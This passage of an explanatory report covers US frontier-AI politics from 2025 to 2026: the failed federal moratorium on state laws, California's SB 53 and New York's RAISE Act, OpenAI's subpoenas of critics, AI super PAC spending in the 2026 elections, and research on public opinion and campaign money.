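Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested this in three online experiments, published in 2025, with about 10,800 people. Some read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, while others read about its immediate harms or its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe without making them less concerned about immediate harms. This is evidence against the common complaint, which Weiss-Blatt shares, that talk of extinction distracts the public from present problems. But the researchers measured opinions soon after people had read a few headlines, so the results can't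 show how long the concern lasts or whether it would affect anyone's vote.

The evidence on legislators is more limited. In 2021 Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 American state legislators. Emails that told a story about AI got about as much engagement as those that offered expert information, and both got more than a plain message about the think tank. The experiment measured engagement through steps such as opening the email or clicking a link, not through votes on bills. It also predates ChatGPT and did not involve news coverage.

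The timing of events in 2026 is only slightly more helpful. Illinois legislators passed SB 315 in May, and the FRONTIER Act's sponsors introduced it in July, so September's headlines can't have caused either. Later coverage may have influenced politicians, but they were also hearing about the same incidents directly from the companies and their own advisers, so even a sharp change in legislators' behaviour that autumn would not show how much the news had contributed.

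## The attempt to block state laws and the narrower bills that passed, 2025

In 2025 Republican leaders in Congress tried to bar states from regulating AI for ten years. The attempt failed, and by the end of the year California and New York had enacted frontier AI safety laws, both milder than the bill Governor Newsom had vetoed in 2024.

### How the moratorium entered the budget bill

The idea seems to have come from Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who proposed a "learning period moratorium" in May 2024, according to Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade*. That December, a House task force suggested preempting state laws with a strong federal standard. Its co-chair, Jay Obernolte, told a conference two months later that "we can't preempt something with nothing".

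When the White House asked for comments on its AI Action Plan in early 2025, OpenAI requested preemption together with a voluntary federal framework, and Google requested national rules for frontier models. Meta asked the government to override state laws that conflicted with its agenda, and Andreessen Horowitz wanted to end state restrictions on developing models. TechNet, a trade group that includes OpenAI, Google, Meta, Amazon and Anthropic, proposed a moratorium on state laws about frontier model development until national standards existed. Microsoft and Anthropic did not mention preemption in their comments. However, Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025) later described the moratorium in that bill as the top priority for companies including Microsoft and Meta.

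The House went further than most of these requests. Its budget bill would have blocked a wide range of state AI laws, not just those on frontier models, and contained no federal rules to replace them. One lobbyist told Obsolete that the proposal came mainly from Andreessen Horowitz, and that larger companies also wanted it but feared they would look greedy if they asked for it.

The House passed the bill by a single vote in May. Budget bills avoid the Senate's 60-vote threshold only if their provisions affect the budget, so Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the Commerce Committee, attached the moratorium to $500 million in new broadband grants. Under the final wording, a state that accepted any of this money and then enforced its AI laws also risked losing its share of an existing $42.5 billion programme. The Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the chamber's rules, allowed the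 moratorium, which surprised many insiders.

Poor, rural states would have found the offer hardest to refuse. Montana's broadband grants equalled 22% of its state budget, while New York's equalled 0.3%. Many of the states under most pressure to accept were Republican and unlikely to regulate AI heavily anyway.

### Who defeated it

The opposition included people who rarely agree, and they had different objections:

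- Forty state attorneys general from both parties warned that they would lose laws against AI-generated sexual images, deceptive deepfakes, rent-setting algorithms and automated phone scams.
- Seventeen Republican governors opposed it, mainly to protect their states' power to make laws. Ron DeSantis of Florida also pointed to child-safety rules he had signed.
- Child-safety groups such as Common Sense Media wanted states to remain free to protect children from chatbots and sexual deepfakes.
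- Republicans who favour states' rights, such as Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, called it an attack on federalism. Greene threatened to vote against the whole budget bill over it.
- Senator Josh Hawley and other Republican critics of large technology companies thought it gave those companies special treatment.

Both the conservative Heritage Foundation and the liberal Center for American Progress opposed the measure, according to *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, a Senate Commerce Committee statement from its senior Democrat, Maria Cantwell. Axios (2025) reported that some Republican senators also worried about the broadband money.

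Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, briefly accepted a compromise that would have shortened the moratorium to five years and exempted laws on child safety and on the use of people's names, voices and images. But exempted laws still could not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI, a condition that would have given companies grounds to challenge them. Blackburn withdrew from the deal on 30 June. She said Congress should not block state laws until it had passed its own on children's online safety and privacy, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Overwhelmingly Strikes AI Regulation Moratorium From Bill*.

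Early the next morning, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. Only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted to keep it. Opposition was weaker than the margin suggests, because even Cruz voted for removal once the compromise had collapsed. A few days earlier, five Republican senators had objected or expressed concern. With all 47 Democrats, they would have had 52 votes, a narrow majority.

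Few of these opponents were defending frontier AI safety laws, which no state had yet enacted. The moratorium threatened many popular laws at once, so it united groups that would probably have ignored a narrower proposal like TechNet's.

### The case for one national standard

Supporters of preemption had a serious argument that differing state laws raise companies' legal costs. In 2025, 38 states adopted about 100 AI measures, according to Reason's *Leaving AI Regulation to the States Could Strangle AI*. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a free-market group, counted 57 definitions of AI in state legislation. A company that sells one product nationwide has to pay lawyers to work out which rules apply. Large companies can afford this more easily than start-ups, which Reason suspects is why Anthropic supports regulation. Supporters of preemption also warned that delays and legal costs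 could help China catch up.

State laws can also affect people who had no vote on them. A developer is unlikely to train a separate model for California, so California's legislature can change a product that people use in Texas. Representatives of both states would at least vote on national rules.

Opponents reply that a patchwork of state laws is less of a problem than it sounds. When Obsolete asked for examples of one state requiring what another forbids, Chilson did not give any. A company can often satisfy several laws by following the strictest, although it still has to pay for legal review of each one. The concern about start-ups applies mostly to laws on subjects such as hiring, because frontier AI safety laws largely exempt small developers. China's AI rules are stricter than American ones in many respects, and its companies have still made rapid progress. This weakens the claim that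 any state regulation would make America lose its lead, though it doesn't prove that regulation is harmless.

The strongest objection to the moratorium was that it offered nothing in place of state laws. When Congress preempts state laws, it normally sets a national rule, as it did for food labels in 1990. Even the weak state smoking laws that tobacco companies used to override local ones contained some restrictions. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote that, without a federal plan, a moratorium would be "the worst of both worlds". Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, complained that the companies asking states to leave action to Congress were also blocking it there. He noted that they had made the same argument against California's 2018 privacy law, and Congress had still not passed a national privacy law.

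Preemption of state laws is one of the main things AI companies want from Congress. If legislators had granted it in 2025, they would have had little left to offer the companies in exchange for accepting federal safety duties.

### The defence bill and the executive order

Cruz said in September that the moratorium was "not at all dead". In November President Trump asked Republicans to put preemption in the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes, and Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, said he would try. The bill's drafters in both parties did not support this, and Republican governors again objected. In early December Scalise conceded that the defence bill was not the best place for it, and Congress passed the bill without it. A separate bill would have needed 60 votes in the Senate, where Hawley and Blackburn still opposed preemption.

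Trump turned to an executive order. After a draft leaked in November, Republican legislators protested and the White House held it back. The president signed a revised version, Executive Order 14365, on 11 December. The Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives its text. It calls for a "minimally burdensome national standard" and tells federal agencies to do the following in the meantime:

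- the Justice Department must set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court;
- the Commerce Department must publish a list of "onerous" state laws and withhold some broadband money from states that have them;
- other agencies must consider attaching similar conditions to their grants;
- the communications regulator must consider a federal disclosure standard that would override state ones.

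The order also required the president's advisers to draft a preemption law for Congress that would spare state laws on child safety, data centres and the government's own use of AI. The child safety exemption addressed one of the main objections from June. The order did not exempt frontier AI safety laws, and its criticism of laws that force developers to disclose information could easily apply to them.

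The order could not cancel any state law. In *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist*, Butler (2025), a privacy advocate who opposes preemption, argues that the communications regulator has no authority over AI companies and that the Justice Department would mostly have to join lawsuits that companies had already brought. Butler also thinks the order showed that the White House knew it lacked the votes in Congress. *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026) reports that DeSantis and Newsom, who disagree on most issues, both criticised the order. But even an unenforceable order can discourage legislators, because a state that depends on federal grants may not want to risk a long court case.

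### From SB 1047 to SB 53

Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025. At first it dealt only with whistleblowers and a public computing cluster, and the Senate passed it 37 to 0 in May. In July, after Newsom's expert group had published its report, Wiener added requirements to publish safety plans and report incidents. The table compares the final texts of the two bills, taken from the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) and GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025).

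| Clause | SB 1047, vetoed 2024 | SB 53, signed 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million in training costs | Over 10^26 operations; main duties only with revenue above $500 million |
| Safety plan | Must meet a duty of reasonable care | Company sets its own standards, then must follow them |
| Release of dangerous models | Banned if the risk is unreasonable | No ban |
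| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut models down | Dropped |
| Outside audits | Yearly from 2026 | Dropped; developer discloses any use of outside evaluators |
| Cloud companies | Must identify large customers | Dropped |
| Incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger |
| Penalties | Up to 10% of the cost of training compute, then 30% | Up to $1 million per violation |
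| New state board | Yes | Dropped |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Yes, mainly for staff who work on risk |
| Public computing cluster | Planned | Planned |

SB 53 is broader in a few respects. It explicitly counts a model's escape from human control as a source of catastrophic risk, and it requires large developers to give the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

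SB 53 drew less opposition from individual companies than SB 1047 had. Anthropic, which had given SB 1047 only lukewarm approval, endorsed SB 53. OpenAI had opposed SB 1047, but its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later wrote that it "did not oppose SB53" and had only asked for it to match other standards. The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 53* (2025) does not list OpenAI, Google or Meta as opponents, though all three had opposed SB 1047. It does list the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, a trade group to which all three companies belong. Anthropic is also a member of TechNet, so it supported a bill that its own trade group opposed, as some energy companies had done during the climate debate.

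The Chamber of Progress, another technology trade group, made an outdated objection to a $100 million computing-cost threshold, which the final bill did not contain. Its objection to publication was stronger, because detailed reports could reveal weaknesses to attackers or competitors. SB 53 lets companies remove such details from published documents, but they must generally describe what they removed and why.

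The California Assembly approved SB 53 by 45 to 7, according to the Senate Rules Committee. The Senate gave final approval by 29 to 8 (LegiScan, *CA SB53*, 2025), and Governor Newsom signed the bill on 29 September. In his signing statement, he presented it as a blueprint for other states while there was no comprehensive federal framework, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

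### New York's RAISE Act

In June, New York's legislature had passed the RAISE Act, sponsored by Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly Member Alex Bores, who later ran for Congress. The state's governor can demand changes after a bill passes. The governor signs the original, and legislators then pass the agreed changes as a second bill. Governor Kathy Hochul has done this with about one in seven bills, more than any earlier governor, according to MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate* (2025).

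Hochul first proposed replacing almost all of the bill's text with that of California's SB 53. City & State New York's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) describes the negotiations that followed. Legislators kept their 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and won a new state office to oversee developers, but lost most of their other provisions. They also won wording that requires developers to explain how they will "handle" risks, while SB 53 requires them to explain only how they "approach" risks.

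| Clause | As passed, June 2025 | As signed and amended |
|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Over $100 million spent on training compute | Revenue above $500 million |
| Unsafe models | Developer may not release them | Developer gives a warning in its safety plan |
| Maximum penalties | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Deaths or serious injuries that count as a catastrophe | 100 | More than 50 |

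The penalties in the table come from Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The change in coverage matters because some developers raise billions from investors before they earn much, and Chinese developers often have lower revenues than American ones. A company with low revenue could train a very capable model and avoid the law's main duties. The change in the last row instead made the law broader, because New York copied California's wider definition of catastrophe.

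Hochul signed the act on 19 December, eight days after Trump's order. The amendments passed the state Senate 58 to 1 and became law in March 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments* (2026). The trade group Tech:NYC (2025) welcomed the similarity to California's law as a step towards reducing the patchwork of state laws. Without help from Congress, states can evidently remove some of the differences that companies complain about.

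### OpenAI's subpoenas

While California was debating SB 53, OpenAI subpoenaed several nonprofits that had criticised it. It was defending itself against a lawsuit by Elon Musk, who wanted to stop it from becoming a for-profit company. At least seven groups eventually said they had received subpoenas.

One was Encode, a co-sponsor of SB 53 with three full-time employees. In August a sheriff's deputy served its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, at home during dinner. Goldman (2025), in *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California's AI safety law*, reports that OpenAI demanded all of Calvin's private communications about the bill. After Newsom signed SB 53, Calvin accused the company of using the lawsuit as a pretext to intimidate its critics. He had waited because he wanted the debate to stay on the bill.

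Kwon replied that subpoenas are a normal part of litigation. Encode had filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments and had not fully disclosed its funding, so OpenAI wanted to know whether it was working with a competitor. Encode said Musk did not fund it and refused to hand over any documents. OpenAI had not pursued the matter by October, according to Calvin.

OpenAI had some reason to ask Encode about Musk, but many of its requests went much further. *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (Field, 2025) describes demands for every donor's name and for all communications about OpenAI's restructuring. Another group had to search for documents about SB 1047, which Newsom had vetoed the year before. The judge in the case had already expressed concern about how much OpenAI was requesting. Joshua Achiam, a senior OpenAI employee, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great".

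None of this proves that OpenAI meant to obstruct SB 53, but the subpoenas were still a burden. The Midas Project, a watchdog with one employee and less than $75,000 in income the year before, could not get legal insurance afterwards. A large company can easily afford such legal costs, which gives it an advantage even when its legal requests are legitimate.

In a letter to Newsom's office, OpenAI also asked California to treat developers as compliant with the bill if they had a safety agreement with a federal agency or had joined the EU's code of practice. Calvin argued that this could have exempted the largest developers from the main duties. The final law includes a much narrower version. State officials may let developers follow a federal rule instead of California's, but only for incident reports and only if the federal rule is at least about as strict.

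### Why the narrower bills passed

Narrowing the California bill made little difference in the legislature. The Senate had passed the final version of SB 1047 by 29 to 9, almost the same as the vote on SB 53. The governor, who had vetoed SB 1047, signed SB 53.

Some of the cuts addressed reasonable objections. The ban on releasing dangerous models particularly threatened open-weight developers, and there was no agreed way to decide when a risk was unreasonable. SB 53 also drew on the report Newsom had commissioned, and the disclosures it requires should give later legislators more of the evidence he had asked for.

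Other changes are harder to explain this way. Newsom's most specific complaint about SB 1047 was that it ignored smaller models, yet he signed SB 53, which kept the same computing threshold and added a revenue test for its main duties. Legislators also added audits to SB 53 and later removed them. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), the audits would not have begun until 2030, so that enough auditors would be available. A shortage of auditors was therefore probably not the main reason for dropping them. CSIS attributes the removal of such duties largely to opposition from industry.

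The remaining requirements cost the covered companies little, because the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, as the law's findings acknowledge. The cuts matched what companies disliked more closely than they matched the reasons Newsom gave for his veto. Although the trade groups still opposed SB 53, removing the expensive duties left the governor with fewer prominent opponents and a bill based on his own experts' advice.

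Even a law that copies existing practice has some effect, because a company that breaks its published plan can now face a fine. The company can still weaken the plan, but it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

A narrow law can also limit what other states attempt. CSIS suggests that SB 53 had a "lock-in effect", and Hochul's use of its text in New York is the clearest example. Bores argued that New York's additions showed SB 53 was only a first step. Illinois lent his view some support in 2026 by enacting the audit requirement that California had dropped.

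## AI money in the 2026 elections

In August 2025, while California was debating SB 53, a group of technology investors and executives committed $100 million to electing politicians who favoured light regulation of AI. Advocates of stricter rules soon built a rival network, with support from Anthropic. By the November 2026 elections, AI super PACs had spent $79 million on races for Congress.

### The crypto industry's example

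The investors were copying Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC. Fairshake and its affiliates spent $133 million on congressional races in 2024, according to the Los Angeles Times. They raised the money early so candidates would know it was there. They used separate committees for Republicans and Democrats so the industry would have allies whichever party won. Their advertisements discussed issues voters cared about and avoided cryptocurrency. They backed many likely winners and spent very large sums to defeat a few critics.

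One of these critics was Katie Porter, who lost a Senate primary in California after Fairshake spent $10 million attacking her. Another was Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, who chaired the Banking Committee. Fairshake spent $40 million to help the Republican Bernie Moreno defeat him. Trump won Ohio by about 11 points that year and Brown lost by less than four, so he might well have lost anyway, but Fairshake claimed the credit. Doug Calidas of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an AI safety group, said members of both parties were scared that the AI industry would spend against them in the same way.

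### Leading the Future and Meta's committees

The investors' new organisation, Leading the Future, shared the strategist Josh Vlasto with Fairshake. It has an affiliate for Republicans, American Mission, and one for Democrats, Think Big. It also funds a nonprofit, Build American AI, which does not have to name its donors. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, gave the super PAC $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave another $25 million. OpenAI itself said it was staying out of the elections.

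Leading the Future wants a single set of national AI rules that would override state laws. Its supporters failed to get this from Congress in 2025, and electing sympathetic members was another way to pursue it.

Meta concentrated on the states, where legislators were passing AI laws. *Lawmakers face mounting tech opposition over AI rules* (Jenkins, 2025) describes its two super PACs. Meta planned to put $20 million into Mobilizing Economic Transformation Across California, which supports candidates for state office there, and $45 million into the American Technology Excellence Project, which does the same nationwide. Campaigns for state legislatures are usually much cheaper than campaigns for Congress, so these sums could have a large effect. Encode, which co-sponsored SB 53, had about $120,000 in its own California committee.

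### Public First and Anthropic's donations

Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, set up Public First to oppose Leading the Future. Its nonprofit arm, Public First Action, funds three super PACs: Jobs and Democracy for Democrats, Defending Our Values for Republicans, and Public First for both. Public First Action supports transparency rules for frontier developers and opposes preemption of state laws unless Congress enacts stronger safeguards.

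Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July. It barred the group from spending the first donation on election advertisements, but most news reports assumed that the money would pay for them. Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* revealed the restriction in the spring. Anthropic disclosed it only when a reporter asked whether the donation complied with a law against political contributions by government contractors. Until then, candidates could believe that Public First had more money for campaigns than it did.

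The restriction may matter less than it seems. Anthropic's money can pay for policy work that other donors would otherwise have to fund, leaving more of their money for elections. Tax rules also bar this kind of nonprofit from making elections its primary activity, which lawyers usually take to mean that it must spend less than half its money on them. Spending more on public education therefore raises the amount it can spend on campaigns.

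Public First Action also doesn't have to name its donors. By April it had passed at least $5.5 million from anonymous donors to its super PACs, according to Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them*. The article noted that this was awkward for a group whose top policy aim was transparency. Known donors to the super PACs included two Anthropic researchers, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million.

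Leading the Future named its donors, but it too faced complaints about disclosure. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises an investigation by The Intercept, says the super PAC routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies. A watchdog group alleged that this broke federal disclosure rules.

### Why the totals differ

Press reports of the networks' money vary widely because some count pledges, some count receipts and others count only spending on congressional races. Leading the Future said in April 2026 that it and its affiliated groups had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). But its main committee reported only $50.3 million to the Federal Election Commission for 2025 (HR NEWS, 2026) and raised another $25 million in the first quarter of 2026. Together that is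 about $75 million, the figure Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* gave in June. The rest of the claimed total was probably a mixture of pledges and money that went to other parts of the network.

Scripps News gives Leading the Future's funding as $125 million, which matches the total that Leading the Future's network gave for 2025. That figure can't be what the super PAC had reported to the commission, because all AI super PACs together had raised $107 million by mid-August, according to *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Jenkins, 2026). Scripps News also says that half of Public First Action's $80 million came from Anthropic. Public First Action announced that total in June, when it had received only the first of Anthropic's two donations.

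The best figure for spending on Congress is $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, from *A crypto and AI money guide to election night* (White, 2026). Molly White is a technology writer and critic of the industry who tracks federal filings. The two networks' own totals add up to $117 million, with $54 million for Leading the Future and $63 million for Public First, as NDTV Profit reports. These totals probably include state races, grants to other groups and running costs. Leading the Future spent $27.4 million on primaries, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*, and about $10 million on the general election.

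| Amount | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|
| $140 million | Leading the Future's announced fundraising by April 2026 | Axios |
| $75 million | Leading the Future's receipts by June 2026 | Michigan Public |
| $54 million | Leading the Future's total spending | NDTV Profit |
| $37 million | Leading the Future's spending on primaries and the general election | UA.News, Stan |
| $63 million | Public First's total spending, by its own count | NDTV Profit |
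| $79 million | All AI super PACs' spending on congressional races | White |

### The campaign against Alex Bores

Leading the Future chose Alex Bores, the Assembly member who sponsored New York's RAISE Act, as its first target. In October 2025 he entered the Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district, in Manhattan. The district is so Democratic that the winner of the primary was almost certain to go to Congress.

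Think Big spent about $8 million against Bores. An early advertisement said laws like the RAISE Act would create a "chaotic patchwork of state rules". Others attacked him over his former job at Palantir, a software company that works for the federal immigration agency, ICE. Mailings urged Democrats to "Reject Bores' hypocrisy on ICE". Bores replied that he had left Palantir because of that work. He also pointed out that Joe Lonsdale, a Palantir co-founder who supported Trump's border policy, had donated to Leading the Future.

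Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026) reports that Public First entered the race in February with $450,000. The group eventually spent about $15 million by its own count. Transformer's *What Alex Bores’ defeat tells us about AI politics* attributes just over $13 million to its Democratic super PAC. Two other groups brought the pro-Bores total to more than $19 million. You Can Push Back, funded by the cryptocurrency billionaire Chris Larsen, spent $3.3 million, and DREAM NYC, supported by AI workers and safety advocates, spent $2.5 million. This explains why some reports put AI spending on the race at $21 million and others at $27 million.

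On 23 June Bores lost to another Assembly member, Micah Lasher, by about 35% to 39%. In his victory speech, Lasher told "the two big AI companies" that he would not take his cues from either. Leading the Future had kept Bores out, but Lasher had also campaigned for stricter AI regulation.

Bores may have lost because of the attacks, since he would have won if a little more than 2% of the voters had switched to him from Lasher. But Lasher also had endorsements from the retiring congressman, Jerry Nadler, and Governor Kathy Hochul, both of whom he had worked for. Former mayor Michael Bloomberg provided at least $10 million to support him. Together with Leading the Future's $8 million, that comes to about $18 million, almost as much as the AI safety groups spent on Bores.

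The attacks may have helped Bores by making him better known and attracting donors. On the prediction market Kalshi, his estimated chance of winning rose from 10% in November, when Leading the Future entered the race, to 31% on the day before the vote. Lasher's also rose, from 61% to 68%, as other candidates fell back. Bores trailed by nine points in an April poll, and polls in May put the gap at four points or less. The odds and polls can't separate the effect of the attacks from that of the money spent on his behalf.

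Leading the Future had setbacks after its victory in the primary. Public First Action said it raised $20 million in ten days around the vote, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Brockman later dropped a plan to give Leading the Future another $25 million after OpenAI employees strongly objected. In October the investor Ron Conway, the group's only named Democratic donor, said he would not give again.

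### The November results

Leading the Future backed 48 candidates, of whom 41 (85%) had won seats in Congress when NDTV Profit reported the count, with two races still undecided. Ten of Public First's 17 candidates (59%) won.

A win rate depends mainly on which races a group enters. A committee that gave $10,000 to each of 40 certain winners and $5 million to each of eight losers would win 83% of its races while spending 99% of its money on losing candidates. Fairshake advertised 86 victories in 93 races in 2026. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that Fairshake's candidates had won all 74 races in which they were favourites, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones.

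Leading the Future also spent most of its general-election money on safe seats. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, calculated in late October that only 5% of direct spending by AI super PACs had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future's biggest exception was Republican Senator Darline Graham of South Carolina. Committees linked to it spent $4.1 million to $4.8 million on her, depending on the count, and she lost in a state that Trump had won by 18 points. American Mission spent more than $500,000 each on two Republican House candidates, Laurie Buckhout and Aaron Flint, who also lost.

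The best-known winners backed by Public First were state legislators who had written AI laws. Scott Wiener won a House seat in California after Public First gave $3 million to a committee supporting him. Manny Rutinel, who had helped write Colorado's 2024 law on AI discrimination, defeated Republican congressman Gabe Evans. You Can Push Back spent $977,000 on Rutinel's primary campaign, and Public First's network later spent $600,000 against Evans, according to White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*.

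Neither network deserves much credit or blame for the November results, because Democrats did well across the country. Several of Public First's losing candidates were Republicans, as were the losing candidates on whom Leading the Future spent the most. Neither group's win rate measures how much its spending changed the results.

### Persuading voters and frightening politicians

Candidates with more money usually win, partly because donors prefer likely winners. In 2026 the side with more outside money won 230 of 332 two-candidate races, according to PaidForPolitics' *Did the money win?* (2026). To separate cause from effect, the economist Steven Levitt compared House races in which the same two candidates faced each other more than once, in a 1994 study. This removed most of the influence of the candidates' own strengths. He found that an extra $100,000, in 1990 dollars, changed a candidate's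 share of the vote by only about a third of a percentage point.

Field experiments also suggest that campaigns change few minds in general elections. In 2018, the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 such experiments, mostly on door-to-door visits, telephone calls and mail. The average effect on voters' choice of candidate was close to zero. Campaigns had more influence in primaries, where voters can't rely on party to choose a candidate. Television advertisements can also persuade voters, but the effect is often brief. When Alan Gerber and colleagues randomised the timing of advertisements in a Texas governor's race, most of the effect disappeared within about a week.

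This evidence suggests that Leading the Future was sensible to concentrate on primaries. It also makes the claim that advertisements hurt Bores more plausible than the claim that they could have saved Graham.

Donors can still benefit if their candidate would have won anyway, because a grateful politician may listen to them. In another experiment, Kalla and Broockman worked with a campaign group that asked congressional offices for meetings. Senior staff and members attended about three times as often when the group said the people coming were donors. But access doesn't guarantee agreement. Leading the Future spent over $2 million supporting Byron Donalds for governor of Florida, and Donalds then came out in favor of state AI regulation. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of its main beneficiaries, called for federal guardrails.

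Deterrence is harder to measure. The economists Marcos Chamon and Ethan Kaplan argued in 2013 that an interest group can influence politicians by threatening to fund their opponents. If the threat works, the group doesn't have to spend the money, so its recorded spending understates its influence. Attacking Bores could similarly have succeeded if it deterred other legislators from proposing AI rules, even if it changed no votes in Manhattan.

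There is little sign so far that the spending has strongly deterred legislators. Illinois was one of the first four states where Leading the Future planned to operate, yet its House passed SB 315 with no votes against. A month after Bores lost, a Republican and a Democrat introduced the FRONTIER Act in Congress. However, some legislators may have quietly dropped or weakened a bill, and those decisions would leave no public record.

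Spending to defeat an opponent can also backfire if the opponent wins. Sherrod Brown ran for the Senate again in 2026 and won, although the crypto industry spent $64 million to stop him. Sheila Warren, a former head of an industry group, called the decision to target him "boneheaded" in IBTimes UK's *'They're F**ked'*. The industry must now deal with a senator it tried twice to defeat, and other politicians have less reason to fear it.

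### When the industry funds both sides

Politicians who support AI regulation have wealthy allies, which makes threats against them less effective. Tobacco companies, by contrast, had no large rival in their own industry paying for the campaign against them. Adam Kovacevich, who runs the trade group Chamber of Progress, thinks the networks Leading the Future and Public First were mainly sending signals. He told Rogelberg (2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*) that Leading the Future wanted to show legislators they would become targets if they regulated AI without consulting the industry, while Public First wanted to show them they would have support.

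Blocking a bill is easier than passing one, as supporters of the Waxman-Markey climate bill found, so equal spending does not give the two sides equal influence over legislation. Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, said after the election that AI regulation "cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate".

Industry money may also narrow the choice of policies. Both networks want AI development to continue quickly in the United States, and neither represents people who want to stop it or who care most about jobs or data centres. A donor that funds much of a movement can influence which of the movement's demands politicians hear, even without giving instructions.

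Critics say Anthropic supports regulation because it would burden competitors. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused the company of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture is when a company or industry bends rules to its own advantage. The claim is plausible because a $20 million audit would cost a developer earning $500 million a year 4% of its revenue, but one earning $50 billion only 0.04%.

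When it announced its first donation, Anthropic (2026) answered that good regulation would mean more scrutiny of companies like itself, and that transparency rules should apply only to developers of the most powerful models. The revenue thresholds in the California and New York laws support this answer for start-ups. In July Anthropic (2026) went further and asked for independent evaluations, civil penalties and a way for governments to slow or block dangerous models. These rules would apply to its own products and could delay a release worth far more than an audit costs.

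This is a better answer to the complaint about start-ups than to the one about large rivals. Anthropic does not publish the weights of its main models, so rules that require a developer to keep control of a model would burden it less than an open-weight competitor. It also wants tighter controls on exports of AI chips and action against companies that copy American models, both of which would hold back its Chinese competitors. There are security arguments for these policies, but the policies would also be good for Anthropic's business.

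Leading the Future's donors have a financial interest too. Andreessen Horowitz invests in many AI companies, which would save money if states could not regulate them. Donors to both networks stand to gain from the policies they support, so legislators can learn more by working out what each clause would cost open-weight developers and smaller companies than by arguing about which donors are sincere.

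## Public concern and its weight in voting, 2023 to 2026

Polls since 2023 have repeatedly found that most Americans want stricter rules for AI, but hardly any voters name AI as their main concern, so politicians can often ignore that majority. In 2026 voters turned against data centres, which house the computers that train and run AI models, though mostly for reasons unrelated to catastrophic risk.

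### How a majority can lose

Business lobbyists do best when voters aren't paying attention, a pattern Pepper Culpepper called "quiet politics" in *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011). Culpepper studied how France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan made their rules on corporate takeovers. Few voters cared about the subject, so politicians deferred to managers' expertise, left much of the work to small groups of insiders, and usually gave managers the rules they wanted. Managers lose much of this advantage once the public is watching, because politicians then have to worry about voters.

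Most of the bargaining over frontier AI bills was quiet in this sense. Anthropic's changes to SB 1047 and Governor Hochul's changes to the RAISE Act concerned clauses that few voters had heard of. But quiet politics can also help a bill's supporters, because safety groups have experts and lobbyists too, and a technical bill can pass easily if hardly anyone outside the legislature is interested.

A minority can outweigh a large majority if its members are more likely to vote on the issue. Suppose that in a district with 100,000 voters, 70% support outside audits of AI developers and 30% oppose them. If 1% of the supporters and 5% of the opponents would change their vote over the issue, a legislator who backs audits gains 700 votes and loses 1,500. To break even, the legislator would need slightly more than 2% of supporters to vote on the issue.

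In the usual American example, gun control, opponents of new restrictions have often been more willing than supporters to choose candidates based on the issue. No similar bloc of voters has formed against AI safety rules. The organised opposition consists mainly of companies and investors, so legislators have more reason to worry about its political spending than about how its members vote.

Public attention can also fade before a bill passes. In "Up and Down with Ecology" (1972), the economist Anthony Downs described an "issue-attention cycle". A problem exists for some time, mostly unnoticed, until an event alarms the public and makes people enthusiastic about solving it. They gradually realise what a solution would cost, lose interest and turn to something else. Downs thought this was most likely when the problem did not directly hurt most people and its causes benefited many of them.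 Catastrophic risk from AI meets both conditions so far.

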